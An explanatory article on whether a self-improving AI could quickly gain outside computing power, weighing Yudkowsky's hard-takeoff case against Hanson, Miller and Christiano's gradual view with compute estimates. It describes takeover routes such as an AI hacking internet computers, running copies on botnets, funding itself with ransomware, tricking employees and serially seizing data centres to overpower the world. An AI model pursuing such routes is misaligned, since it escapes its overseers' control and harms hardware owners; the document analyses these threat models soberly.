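# Could a self-improving AI quickly acquire large amounts of outside computing power?

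## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI capability grows at an increasing pace because AI systems do the work of improving AI. Researchers who think this could happen disagree about how fast it would go, partly because of differing views about hardware. More computer chips make it possible to run more copies of an AI system and to train larger successors. If an AI had to wait for better chips, the pace of the chip industry would limit how fast the AI could improve.

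The claim is that a self-improving AI (one whose own work makes itself or its successors more capable) could quickly gain computing power by getting access to more of the chips that already exist, without waiting for better chips or new factories. It might buy, rent or seize machines that now do other work, or a sponsor might hand them over, and within days it could have many times its earlier computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* (2008) calls such an event a "resource bonanza". Because any one AI uses only some of the existing chips, its share could jump even if chip progress is slow and smooth, as it may be. The computing power that a dollar of AI hardware buys has historically risen by about 30% a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

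### Counting compute

Compute is the field's word for computing power. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations and use the word for both a rate (the operations a machine can do each second) and a total (the operations a finished job took). For example, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the training of INTELLECT-1, a small language model from Prime Intellect, at about 6 × 10²² operations, and the theoretical speed of one of the largest data centres of late 2025 at about 3 × 10²⁰ useful training operations a second. At that rate, the data centre could have finished the job in a little over three minutes.

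Most of this arithmetic runs on AI accelerators, chips built for the calculations inside neural networks. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which, unlike a computer's ordinary processor, do a great many calculations at the same time. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are more specialized. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), compiled by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes them as chips made mainly for the large matrix operations that AI systems use.

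AI chips differ widely in power, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. (The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.) Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by the peak number of operations they can do each second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. It divides a chip's figure by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on the chips' stated specifications, which real machines do not always match. Epoch AI also counts only dedicated AI chips, so its totals leave out the laptops, phones and office servers that an intruder might find easiest to break into.

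### Weights, training and inference

A trained AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them private and let customers use the model only through the company's own interface. Outside machines can therefore run copies of a private model only after a person, or possibly the model itself, has moved the weights onto them.

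Training is the computation that sets the weights. The model processes a batch of examples, and software calculates which direction each weight should move to reduce the model's errors. The software then adjusts the weights slightly and starts the next batch. Developers usually spread this work over many chips by giving each chip part of the batch. Each chip computes its own adjustments, and all the chips must combine their results before any can continue. This exchange happens once per batch, hundreds of thousands of times in a large run, and a slow connection delays every chip.

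Epoch AI calculated how long it would take to train a large model over home internet connections. Its example was DeepSeek v3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters (the weights and a few other learned numbers), which was updated about 235,000 times during training. At an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging the adjustments for one update would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years. Developers avoid this delay by training their largest models on tightly synchronised chips connected by very fast links.

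Newer methods loosen the requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how a Google team trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, with each site computing for longer between exchanges. The connections joined professional data centres and carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, about 30 to 80 times the home connection in the DeepSeek example. This shows that the chips need not all be in one building, though the setup was very different from training on whatever machines happen to be online.

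Inference is the computation that runs a finished model. The weights stay fixed, so two copies working on different problems have nothing to synchronise. One can run in Virginia and the other in Singapore, on different makes of chip. The engineering notes in *Training vs inference* quote a paper on power use in cloud data centres, according to which inference needs fewer chips and less networking than training because it handles only one or a few pieces of data per request. A single copy of a large model can still need several chips, which do have to communicate quickly with each other. At one byte per parameter, for example, a model the size of DeepSeek v3 fills 671 gigabytes, several times the memory of one H100.

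A developer that has finished training a model can use the same chips for inference and run very many copies at once. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The number depends on how much computation each copy spends on a task. If that rises a hundredfold, the chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at a time.

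Compute has uses besides training and inference. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that companies also use a great deal of it to do trial runs at various scales, generate artificial data and develop models that they never release. These uses are important for an AI that does AI research because they are how new ideas are tested.

### Hardware overhang and the narrower claim

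The idea of a hardware overhang is often central to discussions of sudden AI progress. AI Impacts defines it in *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. If the owners of that hardware used it to run the new software, many powerful systems would exist very soon after the first. AI Impacts also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, and powerful systems stay rare for some time.

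An overhang depends on the stock of machines that exists when the software is ready, not on who uses them. A cloud company that installs a new model on its servers because customers ask for it and a developer that moves its own chips from training to inference are both drawing on the overhang. The AI acquires nothing in either case. The claim about outside compute is narrower because it requires the AI, or someone acting for it, to obtain computers that neither the AI nor its developer yet controls.

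There could be an overhang even if the narrower claim is false, for instance because the owners of the hardware would not part with it quickly. The narrower claim could also be true without an overhang, if the first self-improving AI needed an enormous amount of hardware for each copy but still managed to acquire enough machines for a few more.

### Four routes to outside compute

Developers and states would do most of the buying, since they have budgets and can sign contracts. An AI could place orders only through an account that a person had opened for it or that it had opened by deception. A buyer also needs more than chips because, as USCC points out, a GPU in a data centre is of little use without a host server that supplies ordinary processors, memory and storage.

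Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, already own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its rival xAI. An AI agent with a cloud account and a means of payment could also rent machines by itself, though far fewer, with or without its developer's knowledge.

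Seizing computing power can happen in very different ways. An AI could break into computers through flaws in their software and install itself on them. A criminal who had obtained a model's weights could install copies on a botnet, a large group of compromised computers that one party controls without their owners' consent. An intruder would get whichever machines were poorly defended, and would keep them until someone noticed. A state could requisition data centres by law or take them by force, which would give it whole sites with their fast internal networks intact, and perhaps the staff.

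Of the ways to get more compute, being given it would require the least from the AI, whose only role, if any, would be to persuade people to provide it. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use chips allotted by their parent companies, which can change the allotment by an internal decision. A government might do the same for a national project. Members of the public could also contribute computing power. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, had more computing power than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined.

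A developer that reassigns chips it already controls has not acquired outside compute, though the effect on AI research may look similar. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between R&D and serving customers. Cutting off every customer could therefore have roughly doubled its research compute at most.

### Stock, transfer and gain

People who argue about outside compute often confuse the world's total stock of compute with the part that could change hands in a given week. Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s. The amount that could change hands in a week must be much smaller, since most chips are already in use. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, which would be unlikely if large numbers of chips were idle and available to any customer.

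The remaining quantity is the gain in capability from the extra compute, which neither the stock nor the weekly transfer determines. Running a hundred times as many copies of a model provides a hundred times as many workers, but each is only as capable as before. Using the compute for training might instead produce a better model, and combining the two uses can do better than either alone. In an illustrative calculation in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, doubling both training and inference compute raises total output fourfold, because each unit of inference compute runs a more efficient model. How far a similar result would hold for an AI's work on improving AI is a separate question from how many chips it could get.

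The world's stock of compute does, however, limit the jump. A project with a share *s* of that stock can grow by acquisition to at most 1/*s* times its starting size, when it would hold all of it. A project with 1% can therefore grow at most a hundredfold, and one with 20% at most fivefold. Smaller acquisitions show a similar difference. If each project obtained a tenth of the compute it did not yet have, the first would end up with 10.9%, nearly eleven times its starting point, and the second with 28%, only 1.4 times its starting point. A sudden jump of a hundredfold or more is possible only for an AI that starts with 1% or less of the world's compute. OpenAI, with perhaps 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's estimate, could have grown at most about seven- to tenfold.

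How much these limits matter depends on how fast compute would have grown anyway. On a fixed budget, with only the 30% annual improvement in what a dollar buys, a project would need between 17 and 18 years to increase its compute a hundredfold and about six years to increase it fivefold. But budgets have also grown. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace a fivefold increase takes about 14 months.

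The limit also depends on which machines one counts. If home computers are among the machines an AI might acquire, the world total used to calculate the project's share must include them. That total is growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the limit holds for a jump within days or weeks but loosens over longer periods. The limit is of almost no use for predicting the growth of an AI copy that has escaped from its developer's computers, because the copy starts with a share close to zero. Its growth is limited by how many machines it can get and keep.

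## The case that an AI could jump to far more compute within days

Yudkowsky wrote *Hard takeoff* in late 2008 during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). A hard takeoff is a rise from modest to far superhuman ability that is too fast for people to respond to. Yudkowsky expected one mainly because an AI that rewrites its own ways of thinking can use each gain to find the next. He also thought that several events, including a sudden increase in hardware, could turn slow self-improvement into fast self-improvement.

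### From a thousand processors to the internet

Yudkowsky's example begins with a moderately capable AI running on a cluster of a thousand CPUs, the processors found in ordinary computers. The AI can improve itself, but it calculates that it will need fifty years just to make the changes it has already thought of. Yudkowsky says this AI is, for practical purposes, standing still.

The AI therefore turns to the machine code of widely used software, such as operating systems, internet routers and the services that look up web addresses. It finds flaws and takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky thinks this might not require anything people would call genius. He suggests that people are bad at code because they have no sense suited to it, like someone without a visual cortex who has to paint a picture dot by dot. An AI might succeed by applying fairly simple reasoning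 to millions of bytes.

The AI might also get the machines legally. If it found a service with almost unlimited demand, it could rent a huge amount of computing power, use half to earn enough to pay for all of it, and keep the other half for its own work.

How much the new hardware improves the AI's thinking depends on its software. With a poor algorithm, thousands of times more computing power might bring only a small gain. Yudkowsky says he would not fear Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon. He also compares human chess players with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions, and programs of that kind usually need exponentially more computation for each equal step up in strength. Human players seem to gain equal steps from equal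 amounts of extra study, because they learn patterns that let them ignore most moves.

He suggests, as an illustration, that an AI somewhere between the two might improve only ten times faster with 10,000 times the computing power. At that speed, the fifty-year programme would still take five years. The AI might get its ten million processors within days, but they alone would not make its ability rise rapidly.

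Yudkowsky answers that every later improvement will run on all the new hardware. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a commercial example of the same effect. An innovation that costs $1 million and makes all of a company's processes 1% better is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a change to the AI's code that was hardly worth finding on a thousand processors may be well worth finding on ten million. Some of the extra work can then go into looking for the next change.

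Running on more processors does not guarantee that an AI's progress will accelerate. A 1% improvement is still 1% on any number of processors. Progress accelerates only if the extra processors speed up the AI's search for new improvements by more than the growing difficulty of finding them slows it down.

### The uranium pile

Yudkowsky compares the AI to a pile of uranium to explain how more hardware could matter so much. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape before they hit anything, and the reaction dies out. If someone adds more of the same uranium, each neutron is more likely to split an atom before it escapes. Above a certain size, the pile is critical, meaning that the reaction sustains itself, and with a little more uranium the reaction grows. Likewise, an AI's improvements might die out on a small cluster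 but lead to further improvements on a large one, even though the move itself didn't change its software.

The 2013 paper describes the first time people did this with real uranium. In December 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Fermi had calculated that it would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. The team suppressed the reaction with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and then slowly pulled one out in stages. After each pull, the neutron level rose and settled. After the last, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

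Yudkowsky says he does not intend this as an argument by analogy. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict the critical layer, while nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's ability to improve itself depends on its hardware. The comparison therefore shows that such a threshold is possible, but gives no reason to think that any particular AI is close to one. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI is harder to control than a pile of uranium. Uranium bricks do not push the cadmium rod back out, but a capable AI may look for ways around whatever is limiting it, possibly by stealing computing power.

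He restricts the argument to an AI that is already improving itself, even if slowly. More hardware would not have this effect on an AI that is merely stupid. He expects a self-improving AI to speed up somewhat even if it never reaches the threshold, because it would have more computing power to spend on improving itself.

*Hard takeoff* also contrasts hominid brains, which grew about fivefold over some five million years, with a successful AI, which might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky uses the contrast to argue that human history is a poor guide to how an AI would develop. He does not derive the five minutes from the speed of networks or the number of vulnerable computers.

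An AI could increase its compute 10,000-fold by acquiring existing hardware only if it began with 0.01% of the world's compute or less. On Epoch AI's estimate of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025, that is about 1,600 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI had at least a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky's example therefore fits a small laboratory or an escaped copy of an AI much better than the largest developers.

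### Why existing hardware might be enough

A self-improving AI could also try to design better chips and have factories make them. Yudkowsky expects it to leave this until later because it would prefer whatever investment grows fastest. His example compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. An AI that could reinvest the hourly return every hour for a year would end up with about 6,300 times what it started with. Rewriting code can produce gains very quickly, while building a chip factory takes years. Buying time on existing processors falls between the two in speed, and it also makes later improvements to the code more valuable.

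Yudkowsky cites the evolution of the brain as evidence that existing hardware could support large gains. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better organisation, the brain's equivalent of software. If each equal step up in intelligence required exponentially more computing power, as some people argue, the path from *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, to modern humans should have required an enormous increase in brain size.

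Yudkowsky also infers from the growth of hominid brains that better software had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and additional thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy, but hominid brains became larger. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox: when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

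This is reasonable evidence against the idea that intelligence always needs exponentially more hardware. It is much weaker evidence that a sudden increase in hardware would help, because brain size and organisation changed together over millions of years, and size changed only by a factor of a few. Yudkowsky accepts that the record provides very little quantitative information. He says he knows relatively little about the returns on size, and that most of the story in AI has been about software.

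Yudkowsky does describe one way hardware alone might start an intelligence explosion. In his scenario, researchers have an AI design that can already make significant improvements to itself. An incautious group with plenty of computers gets excited about the early results and runs the design on 100,000 times as much computing power, and its self-improvement takes off. Yudkowsky sees very little way to estimate how likely this is. The hardware for it now exists: a group that had tested a system on three H100s could give it 100,000 times as much compute in a data centre the size of Colossus 1. The AI would not have to ask for the extra compute, and no one would have to hack into other computers to get it. This would involve outside compute only if the group did not already control the data centre.

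### Where the hardware would come from

In the same debate, Shulman, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), considered how a project could get so many machines. He was writing about brain emulations, hypothetical programs that copy a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. He imagines a project whose thousands of human employees are already making good progress. Once running an emulation of an engineer becomes cheaper than hiring a human one, the project can copy its best engineers, limited only by its hardware. In his simple growth equation, ten times as much hardware could turn steady progress into an explosion.

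A national government that backs the project can give it a large part of the computing capacity in the country's server farms. Shulman expects this to be enough to run many millions of copies immediately, since each emulation costs less to run than a highly skilled person earns. He thinks a private project would probably get the same capacity, because a government that learned of the technology would use national security laws to take over the project.

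A private project that somehow avoided this could pay for hardware by selling services. Its emulations, working faster than any human, could produce books, music and computer games, which the project could sell online through an existing company without saying who made them. Customers would receive only the finished work, so the emulations would never have to leave the project's own computers. The profits would pay for research that made each emulation cheaper to run, leaving more profit for further research.

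Shulman also suggests secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who could provide time on server farms. The project could contact them anonymously and prove its success, for example by instantly producing a complex original text on a subject they named. It could then make them extravagant promises, convince them that its aims were good, or threaten and blackmail them. In the discussion that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman adds that the project could offer lenders absurdly high interest rates. But the lenders would have to trust it, because they could not use the courts to collect from a borrower that had carried out an intelligence explosion.

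Most of this applies to other kinds of AI. Any program can run in many copies, and a government, paying customers or a rich sponsor could provide machines for a language model as easily as for an emulation. The assumption about skill applies least well. An emulation of a good engineer can by definition do everything the engineer does, but an AI trained another way may write excellent code and still choose poor research projects. A million copies of it would all have the same weakness. Shulman's proof of success is also dated, since ordinary chatbots now write original text within seconds.

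The three sources would differ in speed. A government could reassign server farms in days if it had already decided to, and a billionaire might do the same with fewer machines. Selling books and games takes longer, because the project has to find customers before it can buy anything. Hanson also disputed the economics, arguing that other firms could invest in research too.

Miller, also an economist, argued in the debate that a buyer could get more computing power for its money by renting off-peak time. A group with $300 million that needed a very powerful computer for only a thousand hours, or about six weeks, could buy a $300 million computer or rent time on roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. Miller's figures are rough, and they depend on owners having a lot of expensive hardware that would otherwise sit idle at night or at weekends.

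### Copies and stolen machines

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, estimates how many copies a digital mind could run on stolen computers. He cites studies that put botnets at anywhere from a few thousand to 350,000 machines. For their computing power he uses Folding@home, whose 290,000 active volunteer machines could together do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. He assumes that the mind could compromise no more computers than the best malware authors, that personal computers would become a hundred times as powerful, and that one copy would need 10¹³ operations a second. This gives about 12,000 copies, a figure one can reproduce by taking 350,000 machines of average Folding@home speed, multiplying their combined speed by a hundred and dividing by 10¹³.

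Sotala calls this a relatively conservative estimate, but it depends heavily on how much computing power a mind needs. For AIs that do not imitate the brain, he cites figures including 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ operations a second, which would change the result to 1.2 million and 1,200 copies respectively. For brain emulations, he cites a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵. Even at the bottom of that range, the whole botnet would have only about an eighth of the computing power needed to run one emulation in real time, so Shulman's project could not have built its workforce this way. With 12,000 copies, each copy would also have to run across about 29 home computers, possibly in 29 different houses.

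Sotala thinks a digital mind could get more hardware without breaking the law, by earning money for its owner or acting through a front company. Growth by purchase is limited, however, because adding a copy is worthwhile only if it would earn more than its hardware costs. Sotala considers a hard takeoff a real possibility but warns that it may have received too much attention, since an AI that takes years or decades to become powerful could also be dangerous.

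Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives reasons to think that many copies of an AI could work well together. In the excerpt in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom notes that software can quickly make as many exact copies as the available hardware can hold. Copies with the same goal would avoid many of the conflicts of interest that hamper human organisations. A billion copies might also synchronise their databases from time to time, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the past hour. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), an article in the journal *Think*, adds that such copies could soon outnumber people if there is a hardware overhang.

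Yudkowsky instead expects an AI to gain more by using the hardware for one larger mind than for many separate ones that have to explain things to each other. He points out that four chimpanzees are not equal to one human, although a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. But a single mind would be much harder to spread over home computers than separate copies, because its parts would have to exchange information constantly.

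*AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each on the chips used for training, without any outside compute. That would be over a thousand times as many workers as Intel or Google employs. If this estimate is right, outside compute would make the biggest difference to someone who had the weights but few chips, such as a thief or an escaped AI.

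A recent version of the case comes from a variant of *AI 2027*, a fictional but detailed forecast of rapid AI progress published in 2025. In this variant, known as the Rogue Replication scenario, copies of an AI called Agent-2 operate outside their developer's control and gain access to large numbers of servers and AI accelerators, some by hacking and others by semi-legitimate means. An AI in this position might, for example, raise money with ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and then rent data-centre chips from a cloud company rather than break into a data centre. However, the spread would lead to an intelligence explosion only if the copies also managed to do useful AI research.

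### What has to be true

All of these versions need hardware that can change hands, but only some need it to be idle. Miller's bargain and Yudkowsky's "bigger cloud" depend on spare capacity, because a customer can use only what the owner is willing to rent out. Theft and requisition can also take hardware that is in use, since a hacker can slow down or displace whatever the owner was running and a government can order a data centre to drop its other work.

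The hardware must also suit the AI. Yudkowsky's AI ran on CPUs, so it could use nearly any computer on the internet. The largest AI models now need linked accelerators, which most home and office computers lack, so the machines that are easiest to hijack may be of little use. The most useful machines belong to companies that rent them out by the hour and so have good reason to notice if any are hijacked.

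People might react before the AI could get the machines. Yudkowsky sets this possibility aside in his 2013 paper by assuming that nobody is deliberately trying to slow the AI down. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he suggests that an AI that had taken over the internet's poorly defended computers might go on to defend them against other AIs. It would also have to stop the computers' owners from switching them off. A government-backed project would be much less likely to be stopped, since the people best placed to stop it would be supplying the machines.

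More compute must also speed up the AI's progress, and by Yudkowsky's own figures it might not do so by much. If 10,000 times the hardware makes self-improvement ten times as fast, but the next improvements are ten times as hard to find, an AI that has taken over the internet will keep improving at its old pace.

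## The case that outside compute would come gradually and at market prices

Critics of the argument for a sudden jump mostly accept that a successful AI project would end up with more compute. They expect it to get the compute the way a growing company gets office space or steel, by outbidding other users over months or years while its competitors do the same. Hanson gave the economic reasons for this view in a 2008 reply to Shulman. Later writers added that by the time the first powerful AI arrived, slightly weaker AIs would already be using the hardware that proponents of a sudden jump expect it to acquire.

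### Hanson's reply to Shulman

In Shulman's scenario, a project that can run emulated engineers for less than human wages rents more hardware and has the copies make the next version cheaper still. Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion" in the comments that he and Yudkowsky reprint. A firm that sells something for more than it costs to make gets richer, but it does not necessarily get better than others at finding new ways to make money. So a project that is better than others at making emulations will not necessarily be better at making them cheaper. It can invest in research, but so can anyone else with money.

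Yudkowsky answered that the project with the cheapest emulations would also get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative someone gives up. Suppose a human engineer costs $100 an hour, and the project can run an equally good emulation on hardware that rents for $20 an hour. The project could sell an hour of the emulation's work for up to $100. If it uses that hour for its own research instead, it gives up the $100, so by Hanson's reasoning the hour costs it as much as it costs a rival that hires a human.

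Yudkowsky said that the project paid wholesale prices for its emulations while others paid retail, and that this advantage would compound. Hanson replied that if buying from yourself at cost were such a big advantage, firms would join large cooperatives and buy from each other at cost. In practice, conglomerates tend to suffer from inflexible internal prices. They usually do better after a break-up, unless combining their businesses saves money in some other way.

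Hanson also expected the income to arrive slowly, because it might take months or years to get regulatory approval, learn how to sell emulations and wait for customers to reorganise their work around them. He saw no reason for this technology to be more winner-take-all than any other that displaces competitors through lower costs. He thought Shulman's project was behaving as if it expected a war, since it put all its wealth into gaining more.

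Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have had such a head start, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

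Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the team's ability to invent. If a programmer spends 5% of their time reading through code, a tool that makes this instantaneous speeds them up by only about 5%. By contrast, an AI that reasons better may do every part of its work better. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence that clever tools alone do not let a small team take over an industry, but weaker evidence about a project that produces more researchers.

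### Whether rivals could raise the money

James Miller supported Hanson with an argument about capital markets, where firms borrow money or sell shares. He imagined that firm A had a cost-effective emulation design, while firm B had an inferior one and would need a lot of time and capital to catch up. Miller agreed that firm A could make more revenue from an extra dollar. But if investors expected firm B to be profitable in the long run, it could raise all the money it wanted, so firm A's larger profits would give it no financial advantage.

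Miller used "profit" to mean what is left after subtracting opportunity cost. If a firm can earn $22 from one activity or $20 from another but cannot do both, its economic profit from choosing the first is $2. Investors would fund firm B if it offered them more than their next-best investment, even if firm A was earning far more.

The argument is strongest when progress is slow enough for investors to notice it. Yudkowsky conceded something like this when he wrote, "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." (FOOM is his word for an AI's explosive self-improvement.) Hanson replied that the vast majority of such episodes might then be slow, and that anyone who expected a fast one needed a reason to think it would be an exception.

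### How far the answers succeed

Shulman said that Hanson had overlooked the project's monopoly on the design. Because only the project would know how to make a cost-effective emulation, it would get a vastly higher return on research spending than anyone else. In the example above, $1 million rents enough hardware for 50,000 hours of emulated engineering, while the same money buys a rival 10,000 hours of human engineering.

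Hanson could reply that the project gave up income by using its 50,000 hours for research, since it might have sold them for as much as $5 million. That is true, but the project can still do five times as much research per dollar as its rival. If it wanted to grow faster, it could sell the hours first and spend the $5 million on another 250,000 hours. Shulman and Yudkowsky are therefore right that the leader can have a real advantage, and that the advantage can grow.

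But prices limit this growth. As the project sells more engineering, it has to find less eager customers, and the $100 falls. As it rents more hardware, it has to outbid people with more valuable uses for it, and the $20 rises. When the two prices meet, the project can no longer make money by renting more machines. The speed of growth therefore depends on how much hardware the project can rent before then and how quickly owners can hand it over. Neither side estimated these quantities in the exchange.

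The advantage also depends on secrecy. Shulman expected the project to keep its design secret for a time. Legal protection for intellectual property is unreliable, so selling the technology would end the project's monopoly, and competition would drive down its return. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies keep their source code private and sell only products or services. A project could plausibly earn money in the same way without giving away its design, but this example doesn't establish how long a rival would need to develop something similar.

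The investment in rivals that Miller describes could offset a monopoly only up to a point. With five times the money, a rival could match the project's research hours in the example, but it would still have to recruit thousands of engineers, while the project could copy one who already knew the work. Shulman also noted that emulations could run at high speed to learn unfamiliar subjects faster than a firm could hire and train people. The capital-markets argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that one firm would stay ahead for years, but it gives little reason to doubt that a firm could pull ahead in a week, since a rival might not have secured its funding by then.

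A leading firm in a hurry would have trouble borrowing too. Lenders might doubt they could collect the debt, and, as Shulman noted, approaching lenders could prompt the government to seize the project. Capital markets might therefore help either firm less than Miller expected.

These arguments about prices cover buying and renting computing power much better than they cover seizing it. A thief who runs an AI on someone else's server leaves the owner to bear the opportunity cost. Hanson listed a related factor among those that could put one competitor far ahead: if a resource costs much less to grab and defend than it is worth, the first to grab it can gain a further advantage. Government requisition is similar to theft, since officials can decide who gets the machines without outbidding anyone.

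### Why weaker systems might use the hardware first

Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots*, a guest post in the same debate, gives an economic reason to doubt that much spare hardware would be available. More hardware can partly make up for inefficient software. The first group to create a brain emulation, or "bot", would win great prestige, so firms and rich people would pay for one as soon as they could, even at a large loss.

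Miller expected the first bot to run on hardware worth billions of dollars and to be slow, perhaps taking ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one. Everyone would then expect prices to fall until bots were cheap enough to transform society. Governments might spend trillions on their own projects years before bots became that cheap. By the time a project had an efficient design, it would be bidding for hardware against people who had long known that the hardware could run bots.

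A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion among AI safety researchers, argued more generally that if an AI becomes highly capable by using a hardware overhang, an AI with somewhat worse algorithms or training data should arrive a bit earlier, use the same overhang and achieve somewhat less. Most of the hardware would then already be in use when each new system arrived, so no single system would make the whole jump in capability.

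Hardware in use is still available to anyone who can pay enough. Suppose the older AI earns its owner $5 an hour on each chip and the new one could earn $5.50. The new AI's developer would have to pay at least $5 to outbid that owner, so it would gain at most 50 cents an hour from each chip it took over. It could expand, but would have little left over to fund more expansion. If the new AI could earn $50 an hour, its developer could outbid everyone. The earlier-systems argument therefore depends on each AI being only a little better than the one before, and on the earlier AIs being useful enough that people want to fill the world's chips with them.

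One reply in the 2019 thread disputes this assumption of small steps. Someone might discover an idea that suddenly lets AI use existing hardware well. The first AI with the idea would have a large advantage over earlier AIs, which could not exploit the overhang. Much more efficient software could likewise eliminate Miller's long wait for cheaper hardware. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it makes the sudden jump depend on a sudden breakthrough, so the hardware gives people who doubt the breakthrough no separate reason to expect the jump.

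### Christiano's gradual takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the best-known defence of the view that AI will improve in small steps. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that it is usually easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than to do it well. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly weaker AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The weaker AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the stronger one.

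*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay summarising a later debate between the two, reports that Christiano expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky thinks that important inventions often have no predecessor that is nearly as good. He gives the example of the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly rather than enlarging an earlier one that almost worked. He also points to the large gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so it could leave easy improvements unused for a long time. Companies do want useful AI, so they will make any simple change that would make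 their product ten times better.

The same reasoning suggests that companies would not leave useful hardware idle for long, because someone would rent it if an existing AI could do valuable work on it. This part of Christiano's case supports the earlier-systems argument, though it extends what he wrote. A participant in the 2019 thread observed that neither *Takeoff speeds* nor AI Impacts' case against sudden progress discusses hardware overhang or the possibility that an AI might hack its way to more hardware.

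Christiano's forecast gives some reason to expect competition for chips, but it does not rule out a sudden transfer of compute to one project. Because the forecast does not measure who controls the hardware, world output could double in four years while one project increased its own compute tenfold in a week.

Yudkowsky raised another objection when he and Christiano discussed the essay. A slightly worse AI may well exist, but it might not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. The better AI would then get the hardware first. This objection was serious when companies ran their largest AI models on a small part of the available hardware, but it is weaker once boards are already spending heavily on AI that they expect to improve.

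### The hacking threshold

The 2019 thread also contains a proposal meant to avoid the earlier-systems argument. An AI would take over other people's computing centres one at a time, starting with the least secure, by hacking in or tricking an employee into giving it access. It would expand into each centre's machines and use its increased capabilities to attack the next. Eventually it would have to defend itself and find a way to overpower or neutralise the rest of the world.

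The participant who proposed this thought it would be all or nothing. An AI with too low a chance of success would probably get caught before it had taken over enough machines to matter, so few would try. The plan would become feasible only above some threshold, so a slightly weaker AI would not have used the same hardware a bit earlier.

The change could be steep if the AI needs many break-ins to succeed. Suppose it has to take ten centres in a row and one failure ends the attempt. If it has a 50% chance at each centre, its chance of taking all ten is about 0.1%. At 90% for each, this rises to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. An improvement from 90% to 99%, which might look small in a test of individual break-ins, would more than double the AI's chance of completing the plan.

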